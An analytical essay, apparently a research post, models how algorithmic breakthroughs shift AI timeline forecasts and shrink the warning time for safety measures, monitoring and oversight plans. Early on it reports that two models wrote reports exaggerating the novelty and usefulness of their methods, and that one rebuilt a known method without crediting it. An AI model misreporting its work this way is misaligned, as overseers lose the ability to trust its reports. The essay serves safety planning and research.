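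According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic wrote in June that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Suppose that in the invented example, small improvements supply 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and breakthroughs supply another 0.2 on average. If AI doubles only the contribution from small improvements, the total rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the share from breakthroughs falls from a half to a third. The forecast date becomes earlier and more predictable.

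*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to improve on a strong existing method. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

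Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after correcting for the slowdown and leaving out gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored well. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models wrote reports that exaggerated how new and useful their methods were.

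Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. So these models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test covers a single problem, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. SDPO is also a training technique rather than a new architecture, so matching it would not show that a model could invent something like the transformer.

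AI has had more success with narrower improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. The paper contrasts these with deeper human contributions such as Muon, a new optimizer that cut training time by 21 percent in 2024. Even Muon's gain would equal only two or three months of ordinary progress if it carried over to large models.

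The same essay describes an AI system that wrote code for one step of a protein-structure program and beat the best human versions by more than 15 percent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that agents make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. Work on exact algorithms of the kind Sherry and Thompson studied is well suited to agents, because a computer can check a proof that an algorithm works. A new architecture whose advantage appears only in large training runs is much harder to check. AI researchers could propose thousands of such designs, but someone would still have to choose which to test at full scale.

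## How a breakthrough distribution changes a forecast

The record provides little evidence of how often breakthroughs come, but a forecaster can still work out how far one would move a date. As an illustration, suppose a capability needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers can supply today. Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, the recent rates that Astral Codex Ten used to explain Cotra's error. Together they add 0.556 + 0.477 = 1.033 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. If growth stays steady, the capability arrives in 6/1.033 = 5.8 years.

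Six orders of magnitude is a guess, but it isn't outlandish, since Davidson's takeoff model has a gap of the same size between AI that can do 1 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. That figure comes from *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 LessWrong post that reran the model with newer data.

### What one jump saves

If a jump multiplies algorithmic efficiency by J and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then

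years saved = log₁₀(J) / g

| Size of jump | Orders of magnitude | Years saved | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 0.85 | 0.8 | 5.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1 | 1.0 | 4.8 years |
| 77-fold | 1.89 | 1.8 | 4.0 years |
| 352-fold | 2.55 | 2.5 | 3.3 years |

Three of these sizes are estimates for the transformer. The smallest, a sevenfold gain, comes from Ho and colleagues, and the other two come from Gundlach and colleagues, at the compute levels of 2017 and 2023. Ho and colleagues equate the sevenfold gain to nearly two years of algorithmic progress, but it moves the date by less than a year because compute is growing too, and the two together add more each year than algorithmic progress does alone.

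A jump in effective compute saves less time when effective compute is already growing quickly. In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the LessWrong post raised that to about 12-fold. A 352-fold jump saves 6.4 years at the first rate and 2.4 years at the second.

The time a breakthrough saves also depends on when growth slows. According to the post, spending limits will probably prevent compute from growing at its current pace much beyond 2030. If physical compute stopped growing after four years in the example, the steady forecast would lengthen to 7.9 years. A 352-fold jump tomorrow would still bring the capability in 3.3 years, so it would save 4.6 years instead of 2.5. The saving is larger because the jump replaces the last part of the growth, which would have been the slowest.

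The formula applies only if the jump comes early enough. A 352-fold jump at the end of year five delivers the capability immediately, but only ten months sooner than it would have arrived without the jump.

### Random jumps, counted in two ways

Now suppose jumps arrive at random, once a decade on average, and each is worth 2.39 orders of magnitude (about 245-fold). The example uses this size because the jumps then contribute an average of 0.239 orders of magnitude a year, half of the 0.477 in the algorithmic trend.

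One way to include them is to add them to the trend. A single jump leaves 6 − 2.39 = 3.61 orders of magnitude for steady growth to cover, which takes 3.61/1.033 = 3.5 years. The chance of at least one jump in that time is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 3.5) = 29.5 percent

and in those cases the capability arrives within 3.5 years. There is a 14.5 percent chance that the first jump comes between then and the old date of 5.8 years, bringing the capability with it. In the remaining 56 percent of cases no jump comes in time. The median therefore stays at 5.8 years, although a large share of the probability has moved more than two years earlier.

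The other way is to assume that the trend already contains the jumps. Steady progress then supplies only the half of algorithmic progress that jumps don't, so effective compute grows by 0.556 + 0.239 = 0.795 orders of magnitude in a year without a jump. If no jump comes within 7.5 years, which has a 47 percent chance, the capability takes 6/0.795 = 7.5 years. If a jump comes within the first 4.5 years, which has a 37 percent chance, the capability takes 3.61/0.795 = 4.5 years. The median is 6.9 years, when the chance that a first jump has occurred reaches one half.

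| | Steady trend | Jumps added to the trend | Jumps already in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth, in orders of magnitude | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Median date | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | 6.9 years |
| Average date | 5.8 years | 4.9 years | 6.1 years |
| Chance within 3.5 years | 0 | 30% | 5% |
| Chance within 5 years | 0 | 39% | 39% |
| Latest date | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | 7.5 years |

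The last column has the same average growth as the steady trend, but its median date is later because most years have no jump, and in those years effective compute grows about sixfold instead of elevenfold. The average date is also slightly later, because a jump that takes developers past the requirement usually gives them more effective compute than they needed.

The choice between the columns depends on whether the trend already includes breakthroughs. Ho and colleagues' trend, for example, covers the period when the transformer was introduced. A forecaster who adds transformer-sized jumps to such a trend counts the same kind of event twice and gets faster average growth than anyone measured. Adding the jumps is correct only if the trend comes from a period without any.

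Estimates of how much the transformer contributed to the trend differ widely. The transformer accounts for about 20 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale in Ho and colleagues' estimate and 72 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, so the one half used in the example falls between them. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after the transformer's release, which counts against the view that a single jump supplied most of the trend. But there would also be no slowdown if the transformer's advantage kept growing as training runs grew.

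Patel and Han estimate progress since 2019, when the transformer was already standard, at 1.57-fold a year. This is a rough check on the example, where the steady half of the trend is 1.73-fold a year. It favors the last column, but their training runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and their comparison excludes everything developers do after pretraining.

The choice matters a great deal to someone worried about early arrival, because the chance within 3.5 years is six times as high in one column as in the other. By five years the chances are equal, because one jump is enough to meet that date in both columns and the chance of one jump is the same.

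### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the version in which the trend already contains the jumps and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Within 1 year | Within 3.5 years | Within 5 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 5% | 39% | 6.9 years |
| Fat-tailed jump sizes | 1.2% | 10% | 20% | 7.4 years |
| Requirement three orders of magnitude away | 10% | 30% | 100% | 3.8 years |
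| Two-year delay before a new design works at scale | 0 | 1% | 26% | 7.5 years |

In the fat-tailed row, jumps still average 2.39 orders of magnitude, but their sizes in orders of magnitude follow an exponential distribution. Half are now smaller than 45-fold, and 8 percent exceed a millionfold, enough to cover the entire distance alone. Whether the fat tail shortens timelines depends on the part of the distribution being considered. Arrival within a year becomes about 80 times as likely, but arrival within five years becomes half as likely, because most jumps are now too small to bring the date forward that far.

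This tail is probably too fat. Gundlach and colleagues did find skewed gains in their small experiments, but none was anywhere near a millionfold.

The closer requirement matters because the distance shrinks as AI improves. *Takeoff speeds update* put the AI systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and full automation at 2 × 10³², a gap of 5.3 orders of magnitude. Two more years of 12-fold annual growth would leave just over three. From there, one jump in the first year would bring the capability within that year, whereas with six orders of magnitude to go, it would take three. At the same breakthrough rate, the risk of sudden arrival therefore rises from almost none to substantial as the requirement gets closer.

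The delay row assumes that nobody has yet found the next design. If researchers had already found new designs and were still scaling them up, better models could keep arriving at the old rate. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may keep their best techniques unpublished, so an outsider may not know which is true.

A gain that builds up with scale postpones a capability less than a fixed delay does. If someone found a design tomorrow with the transformer's profile, its gain would start at 77-fold and grow as compute to the power 0.33. With compute rising 3.6-fold a year, that growth would add about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year to the steady trend. The capability would arrive in 3.4 years, compared with 3.3 years for an immediate 352-fold jump.

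Kokotajlo raised the possibility that a breakthrough could change the slope of progress instead of its level. Suppose progress again follows the steady trend, but discoveries that double the pace of algorithmic progress arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year, and only the first one counts. Even if that discovery comes tomorrow, the capability takes 4.0 years to arrive, because faster growth needs time to accumulate. The chance of the capability arriving within five years is 28 percent, compared with 39 percent when breakthroughs are jumps. A discovery in year five brings the capability forward by about three months, whereas a 245-fold jump at that point would achieve it immediately.

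### When scaling is not enough

In all these versions, developers eventually reach AGI without a breakthrough. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by contrast, assumes a breakthrough is necessary. It lists about seven events that must all happen, including the discovery of fundamental algorithmic improvements that let computers perform brainlike functions, and estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities quickly gives a small number; seven events at 50 percent each, for example, have a combined probability of 0.8 percent.

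Yudkowsky's argument that either deep learning or a new paradigm would bring AI early has the reverse structure. A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum thread about David Roodman's 2020 review of Cotra's report, describes how to model both structures. The model draws a date for each route or condition, then takes the earliest date if any one is enough or the latest if all are necessary.

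The forecast depends heavily on whether a breakthrough is an alternative to scaling or is needed as well. In the example, scaling reaches its requirement in 5.8 years, and a breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year. With these same inputs, the capability arrives after an average of 4.4 years if either would be enough alone, and 11.4 years if both are necessary. If both are necessary, there is also a 14 percent chance that it takes more than 20 years.

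The late tail gets much longer if the forecaster is unsure of the arrival rate. Suppose the rate has an average of 0.1 a year but follows an exponential distribution, so that values near zero are quite possible. The chance of still having no breakthrough after t years is then

10 / (10 + t)

This gives a 33 percent chance that the wait lasts more than 20 years and a 17 percent chance that it lasts more than 50. One in seven waits lasts more than 60 years, after which Maresca's model counts transformative AI as never arriving. The average wait is infinite, and some of the possible rates are so low that the wait would last for centuries. Li and colleagues found a tail of the same shape when r might be barely above 1.

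Few forecasters are sure that a breakthrough is necessary. If this forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that one is, and otherwise expects steady growth to succeed in 5.8 years, the median stays at 5.8 years. But the 90th percentile becomes 10 years and the 95th becomes 30.

Such a forecast can change abruptly. If the capability has not arrived after 5.8 years, the forecaster learns that scaling was not enough. If there has also been no breakthrough by then, the median remaining wait jumps from near zero to 16 years.

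### Leftover probability and adjustments by hand

The calculation with a 20 percent chance is an example of mixing in a leftover probability:

final forecast = (1 − w) × model's forecast + w × some other forecast

Here w is the weight on everything the model omits. This method is easy to apply and needs no jump size. The harder and more important step is choosing the "other forecast", which forecasters should report along with w. If 10 percent goes to "never", as in one extension of Davidson's model of repeated trials, every date becomes a little less likely. If the same 10 percent goes to sudden arrival in the next few years, planners face a risk that the smooth model put at zero.

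Roodman objected to this kind of averaging in Cotra's forecast. Her anchors contradict one another, and he thought averaging them discards information, because in principle they all measure the same thing. The standard way to combine independent measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result.

When two forecasts disagree about whether AI needs a breakthrough, a forecaster should keep both and weight them by probability rather than multiply them. Suppose one forecast assumes scaling is enough and gives 6 years with a standard deviation of 1, while the other assumes it isn't and gives 20 years with a standard deviation of 5. At most one of them can be right about what AI needs. If both are bell curves, multiplying them gives about 6.5 years with a standard deviation of just under 1, which removes the late tail even though nobody has learned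 that scaling will work. Several people in the thread made the same point about Cotra's anchors, which are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will look like.

Published forecasters mostly adjust their percentiles directly instead of using the formula. In AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Eli Lifland moved his median about a year and a half later and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He did not attribute these changes to a possible need for a breakthrough, but that possibility would also move the late percentiles much more than the median.

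One of his colleagues made a similar change in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, lowering the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent. In the model, automated coding arrives by 2035 in about two-thirds of the cases where it hasn't arrived by 2030. After the adjustment, it does so in only half of them, so the change does more than postpone every date by the same amount.

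The same forecaster also made a quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months, to allow for delays that the model may not include. Each takeoff also got a randomly chosen maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to allow for automated chip research and production. Neither change gives a breakthrough its own arrival rate, and the six-month minimum, where it applies, would lengthen a takeoff that a sudden jump had made shorter than that.

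In 2025, Kokotajlo widened his distribution on both sides. In 2026, he was slightly more confident in the model, after forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and the speedup of programmers had given him nearly the same date. That agreement gives some protection against errors in any one measure, but a new architecture could move all three trends together.

### What survives an uncertain arrival rate

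All the main results so far use a rate of one breakthrough per decade, or 0.1 a year, but the 90 percent interval for that rate runs from 0.005 to 0.47 a year. When breakthroughs add jumps on top of the trend, the chance of arrival within 3.5 years is 2 percent at the low end of that interval and 81 percent at the high end. The median moves much less, from 5.8 years to 3.5.

Averaging over the exponential distribution of rates gives a 26 percent chance of a breakthrough within 3.5 years, close to the 30 percent from a fixed rate. The similarity is no reason for confidence, because a different distribution could fit the record of one transformer in ten years about as well and give a noticeably different answer.

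If the trend already contains the jumps, it also limits how common they can be. Their arrival rate multiplied by their size in orders of magnitude cannot exceed the whole of algorithmic progress:

arrival rate × log₁₀(J) ≤ 0.477

Jumps of 245-fold can then come at most once every five years on average, and tenfold jumps at most about once every two years. This limit excludes more than half of the interval for the larger jumps. It would be too strict if the trend came from a decade with unusually few breakthroughs.

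Within that limit, the median for 245-fold jumps stays between 5.1 and 7.4 years whatever the arrival rate, and the chance of arrival within 3.5 years never exceeds 16 percent. So for a forecaster who accepts the measured trend, the choice of arrival rate has a fairly small effect on the median. The chance of a very early date remains uncertain, and it depends more on whether the trend already includes breakthroughs than on any other choice in the example.

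The years saved by a jump of a given size don't depend on the arrival rate. Someone with no opinion about when the next breakthrough will come can therefore still use the formula to work out how far to move the forecast once it does.

The forecast loses this stability if a breakthrough is necessary. The median wait for one is 18 months at the top of the interval and 139 years at the bottom. If scaling can succeed alone, the latest date is about 11 years away, even at the highest jump rate the trend allows. Almost all the probability a forecaster assigns to dates decades away therefore comes from doubt about whether scaling is enough.

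## What breakthroughs do to warning time and safety preparation

A breakthrough can shorten lead time, the gap between a usable warning and the capability itself, even if it barely changes the median date.

### Lead time and build time

Subtracting the time it takes to build a safety measure from the lead time gives the margin:

margin = lead time − build time

If the margin is negative, the capability arrives before the safety measure is ready. In the previous section's example, effective compute grows by 1.033 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose people get a usable warning when effective compute is 1/100 of the requirement, and the safety measure takes 18 months to build. The table shows what happens if a jump comes right after the warning.

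| Jump | Lead time | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | −6 months |
| 77-fold | 1 month | −17 months |
| 352-fold | none | −18 months |

Any jump larger than about 2.8-fold during those 18 months makes the measure late. If such jumps come once a decade on average, the chance of one in that period is 14 percent. Across the 90 percent interval for the arrival rate, the chance ranges from under 1 percent to 51 percent. A jump of more than a hundredfold could also come before the warning and leave no lead time.

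If developers start safety work now, they don't have to depend on a warning, and the early tail of the forecast then matters more than its median. A safety measure that takes three and a half years would never be late under the steady trend. It would be late 30 percent of the time if jumps come on top of the trend and 5 percent of the time if the trend already includes them, even though the median date is no earlier in either case. A 5 percent chance of being late justifies starting now if the harm from being late would be more than 20 times the cost of the work.

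Jumps change the decision most when a safety measure takes about as long to build as the lead time. A measure that takes a month would be ready in most cases despite a jump, and one that takes ten years would be late even with smooth progress.

### What an ideal observer could detect

Once AI does all the research on AI, evidence that progress is accelerating would be an important warning. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could get that evidence. In their setup, the observer records the waiting times between improvements and then decides whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate (r = 1) or ever faster (r = 1.386, as in Chan and colleagues' example). The observer may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time in either case. The total gains in the table follow from Li and colleagues' other figures, and the time left is the time until A becomes infinite.

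| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Average time until decision | Average time left | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 |

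With tenfold jumps, the observer becomes confident about nine days before the end, after efficiency has risen by five orders of magnitude.

The early waits reveal almost nothing because the rate has hardly changed. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the rate has shifted by kℓ after k improvements, and the evidence from the next wait is proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n waits gives roughly ℓ²n³/3. The observer needs that total to reach a fixed level, so n must be proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For a 5 percent error and small ℓ, the result is

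n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

With 1 percent improvements, ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives 129, almost exactly the figure in the table. If ℓ were a thousand times larger, the observer would need a hundredth as many improvements, but each would cover a thousand times as much progress on a logarithmic scale, so the observer would decide after ten times as much progress.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. Their observer sees every useful improvement as it arrives, and knows the original arrival rate and how much each improvement would raise it. Any acceleration begins when the observer starts watching. Li and colleagues think, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the original rate might need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements. With doublings, that would leave around two weeks instead of 1.7 months. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration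 might be, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

An observer who accepts more false alarms can act sooner. With doublings, deciding after five improvements instead of nine raises the error rate to about 24 percent but leaves almost five months to act instead of 1.7. The extra time is probably worth the higher error rate if a precaution takes little effort and developers can easily reverse it.

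Real monitors also have information that the model omits, such as how much AI helps each researcher, but this evidence can be hard to interpret. METR had extensive access to private data for its study of research at Anthropic, yet it writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. In its related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days later. At the recent pace, time horizons double in about 110 days, so outsiders learned of a possible warning about one doubling late.

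### How delays lengthen the warning

The observer's deadline is the moment A becomes infinite, which cannot happen if each improvement takes time to affect research. Li and colleagues modeled this delay by making research labor depend on the algorithms from a fixed time earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current algorithms. A then stays finite for any r and any fixed delay, with or without random jumps.

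Growth can still be extremely fast. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a total gain of 100-fold grows to 10,000-fold after about 6.4 months and 100-million-fold after about 13 months.

For safety preparation, the time AI takes to reach a particular level matters more. In Li and colleagues' calibration, the smooth equation produces a thousandfold gain in about 16 months without a delay. Adding a three-month delay and solving the equation numerically gives about 33 months. The time between a tenfold and a thousandfold gain increases from under 6 months to about 16. Their detection times therefore seem too pessimistic as estimates of real lead time, especially for new architectures.

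But a delay does not make the first jump smaller. If a new architecture multiplies efficiency by 100 and the resulting model already has a dangerous capability, the danger is present however long the model would take to improve its successor.

### The continuity assumption in Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability won't make large jumps. They conclude that developers can test safety methods repeatedly and find flawed assumptions as capabilities improve. They also conclude that developers can prepare for capabilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful ones for later.

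Both conclusions depend on continuity. Suppose a method for supervising AI works until the AI is much more capable than its supervisors. With gradual progress, developers would probably see small failures first and could fix the method. After a jump, the first failure might be serious. The new system might also have capabilities that developers had planned to deal with later, so there would be no safeguards for them.

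Shah and colleagues also propose that developers time their preparations using forecasts of when AI will reach dangerous capability thresholds. If a forecast leaves out jumps, those preparations could be late. They consider very powerful AI plausible by 2030, so they want "anytime" measures that developers can put in place quickly, and they concentrate on ones that fit easily into current methods of training and running models. Such measures give some protection against a jump that the forecast missed.

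That prepares developers better for an early date than for a new architecture. A measure that takes a week to apply to a transformer might take months to adapt to a different design. Tools that interpret a network's internal workings seem especially likely to need such adaptation. Restrictions on what an AI system can access should carry over more easily, since they don't depend on how the system works inside.

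Using AI to supervise other AI systems also depends on gradual progress. Shah and colleagues expect human oversight to become harder as the capability gap between supervisor and system widens, so they plan to use AI to help. If progress is gradual, a model that developers have already tested can supervise a slightly better one. After a breakthrough, the best tested model may be far less capable than the system it has to check.

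AI progress has been fairly smooth so far, which supports continuity as a working assumption. But a jump is still possible within the next few years, and that is when the plan would most need a backup.

### Triggers for safety tests

Developers can discover a dangerous capability only if they test for it, so the timing of tests limits how much warning they get. Some early company frameworks used effective compute to decide when tests were due. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for one after every twofold increase.

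At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute quadruples about every seven months. A rule triggered every three months would therefore normally take effect before one triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute. The compute rule would matter mainly when progress was unusually fast, and it should be most useful during a breakthrough, because a 352-fold gain covers more than four fourfold increases at once.

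But the compute rule works only if developers measure the gain correctly, which is difficult when the gain depends on scale. In the earlier example, the new design only matches the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP but is worth a thousandfold gain at 10²⁴. If the last tested model used the old design and 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of the new design at 10²⁴ FLOP would be a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute. A developer who had tried the new design only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would count that run as a twofold increase, too small to trigger a test under the fourfold rule.

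The error continues after the switch. In this example, every fourfold increase in compute with the new design has the same effect as an eightfold increase with the old one, so if developers space their tests by physical compute, the tests will be too far apart.

Developers could reduce the problem by tracking how much compute the old design would need to match the loss they observe during training, and testing the model when that figure had risen fourfold. This would catch a scale-dependent gain as it appeared, but it would stop working if the new design's loss fell below the old design's plateau. Loss is also a poor measure of gains from training after the main run, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Testing capabilities directly and regularly avoids both difficulties.

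Those tests also have weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Even a smooth improvement could then go unnoticed. Kinniment and colleagues also report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

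Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, the second of which covers February to July 2026. If a breakthrough came at a random point in a six-month cycle, an average of three months would remain in the current reporting period. Anthropic also reviews new models before using them internally, so the regular report isn't the only check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and behavioral tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

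### Safety arguments that depend on limited capability

A jump can also undermine an existing argument that AI is safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, could cause a catastrophe. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on safeguards and training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

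This review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a study with more access might have found better evidence for the safeguards. But if their reasoning is right, a breakthrough would remove the main argument for low risk without strengthening the others. The developer would then have to build a new argument after the dangerous model existed.

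Google DeepMind's plan includes the same kind of argument for misuse. Developers can claim that a system is safe because tests show it lacks the capability to cause severe harm. Once it has that capability, they have to show that their safeguards withstand determined attempts to get around them. With smooth progress, they can prepare the second argument while the first still holds, but a sudden jump in capability may leave no time for this.

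Anthropic's report also cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. That experience is reasonable evidence about a slightly better model trained in a similar way, but much weaker evidence about a model with a new architecture.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation. Amodei rejects a general pause but proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

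*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to test a waiting period before new AI models are used. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

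Even if all 126 days came after the warning, lead times would remain short. In Li and colleagues' example, the average time left would rise from 1.7 to 5.8 months with doublings and from 0.3 to 4.4 months with tenfold jumps, though these sums are rough because the two models measure different endpoints. Both totals are far below the 18 months in the safety-measure example, and below the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

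A breakthrough makes each wait more effective, however, because the older model is then much further behind. Suppose a new model would make research ρ times as fast. Research continues at the old pace during a wait of W days, so the project loses

W × (1 − 1/ρ)

days. With the exponent of 0.39 from Chan and colleagues' example, a 60-day wait costs about six hours after a 1 percent improvement, 36 days after a tenfold jump and 54 days after a 352-fold jump. The wait therefore slows research most when developers have the most to check, and nobody has to predict the breakthrough for this to work.

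Anthropic's waiting period, though, applies only to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so developers could still use the new model for other purposes. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a broader rule. Developers would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems in more capable models take longer to find.

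Under annawang's rule, the wait applies once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A new architecture that produced such a gain would trigger the wait, however little compute it used. The rule lets developers keep training during the wait. annawang rejected a ban on this partly because algorithms would keep improving during the ban, so developers could make a larger leap when training resumed.

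Critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations of models complete the self-improvement process. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement.

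Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to develop reliable safety methods. If it takes a year or two, a breakthrough could determine whether the methods are ready in time. If it takes many years, they will be late even with smooth progress, so the case for slowing down doesn't depend on breakthroughs.

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody can foresee the details of a breakthrough, but a company with only a few weeks of warning might spend most of that time deciding what to do.

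### Preparing for both smooth and sudden progress

Most new architectures probably take months to scale up, which is one reasonable objection to giving jumps much weight in safety planning. But those months give people time to react only if someone recognizes the design's potential early. In the scale-dependent example, the new design's gain is already tenfold at 10²⁰ FLOP. A test at that scale uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of a full run at 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers could learn a great deal with little compute by testing promising designs at several sizes. Amodei's proposed legislation would place independent evaluators inside AI companies. If they saw these results, a warning could reach outsiders before the large run finished.

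Another objection is that ordinary progress is already fast enough to cause the same problem. Suppose people treat a time horizon of 40 hours as a warning and need a safety measure ready by 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon doubles just over twice between those two points. That would take 13 months at the average pace of 2019 to 2025 but about seven and a half at the recent pace, so faster growth alone has cut the lead time by almost six months. This weakens the case for treating jumps as a separate problem, and it is a further reason to develop safety measures that work at short notice.

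Preparing for a rare breakthrough also leaves researchers less time to find flaws in current models, and most of the safeguards they design for a hypothetical architecture may turn out to be irrelevant. Shah and colleagues defer more speculative risks for a similar reason. The arrival rate of breakthroughs is so uncertain that moving most safety research to hypothetical designs would be hard to justify.

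The best preparations are therefore measures that help with or without a breakthrough. Strong security, limits on what AI systems can access and monitoring of what they do all reduce harm from current models, and should mostly still apply after a change of architecture. Tests triggered by calendar dates and measured capability work under smooth growth and don't require an accurate estimate of effective compute. Developers can also agree in advance what they will do if a model scores far above the trend, which saves time whether the cause is a breakthrough or an unusually good training run.

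Fixed waiting periods belong on the same list, although they would have to be longer than 14 days to allow much new safety work. Li and colleagues suggest a way to think about their length: they recommend tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date, because the explosion date in their model stays so uncertain.

Developers could also assign a fixed share of AI research labor to safety. In Li and colleagues' equation, moving a fifth of this labor out of capabilities research makes every wait between improvements about 37 percent longer, whatever their size. With 1 percent improvements, the time left after detection grows from 10.1 months to nearly 14, but with tenfold jumps it grows only from 0.3 months to 0.4. With tenfold jumps, most of the benefit would therefore have to come from safety work done before the warning. How much that work achieves depends on how quickly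 oversight research becomes harder, which Li and colleagues recommend measuring along with the budget.
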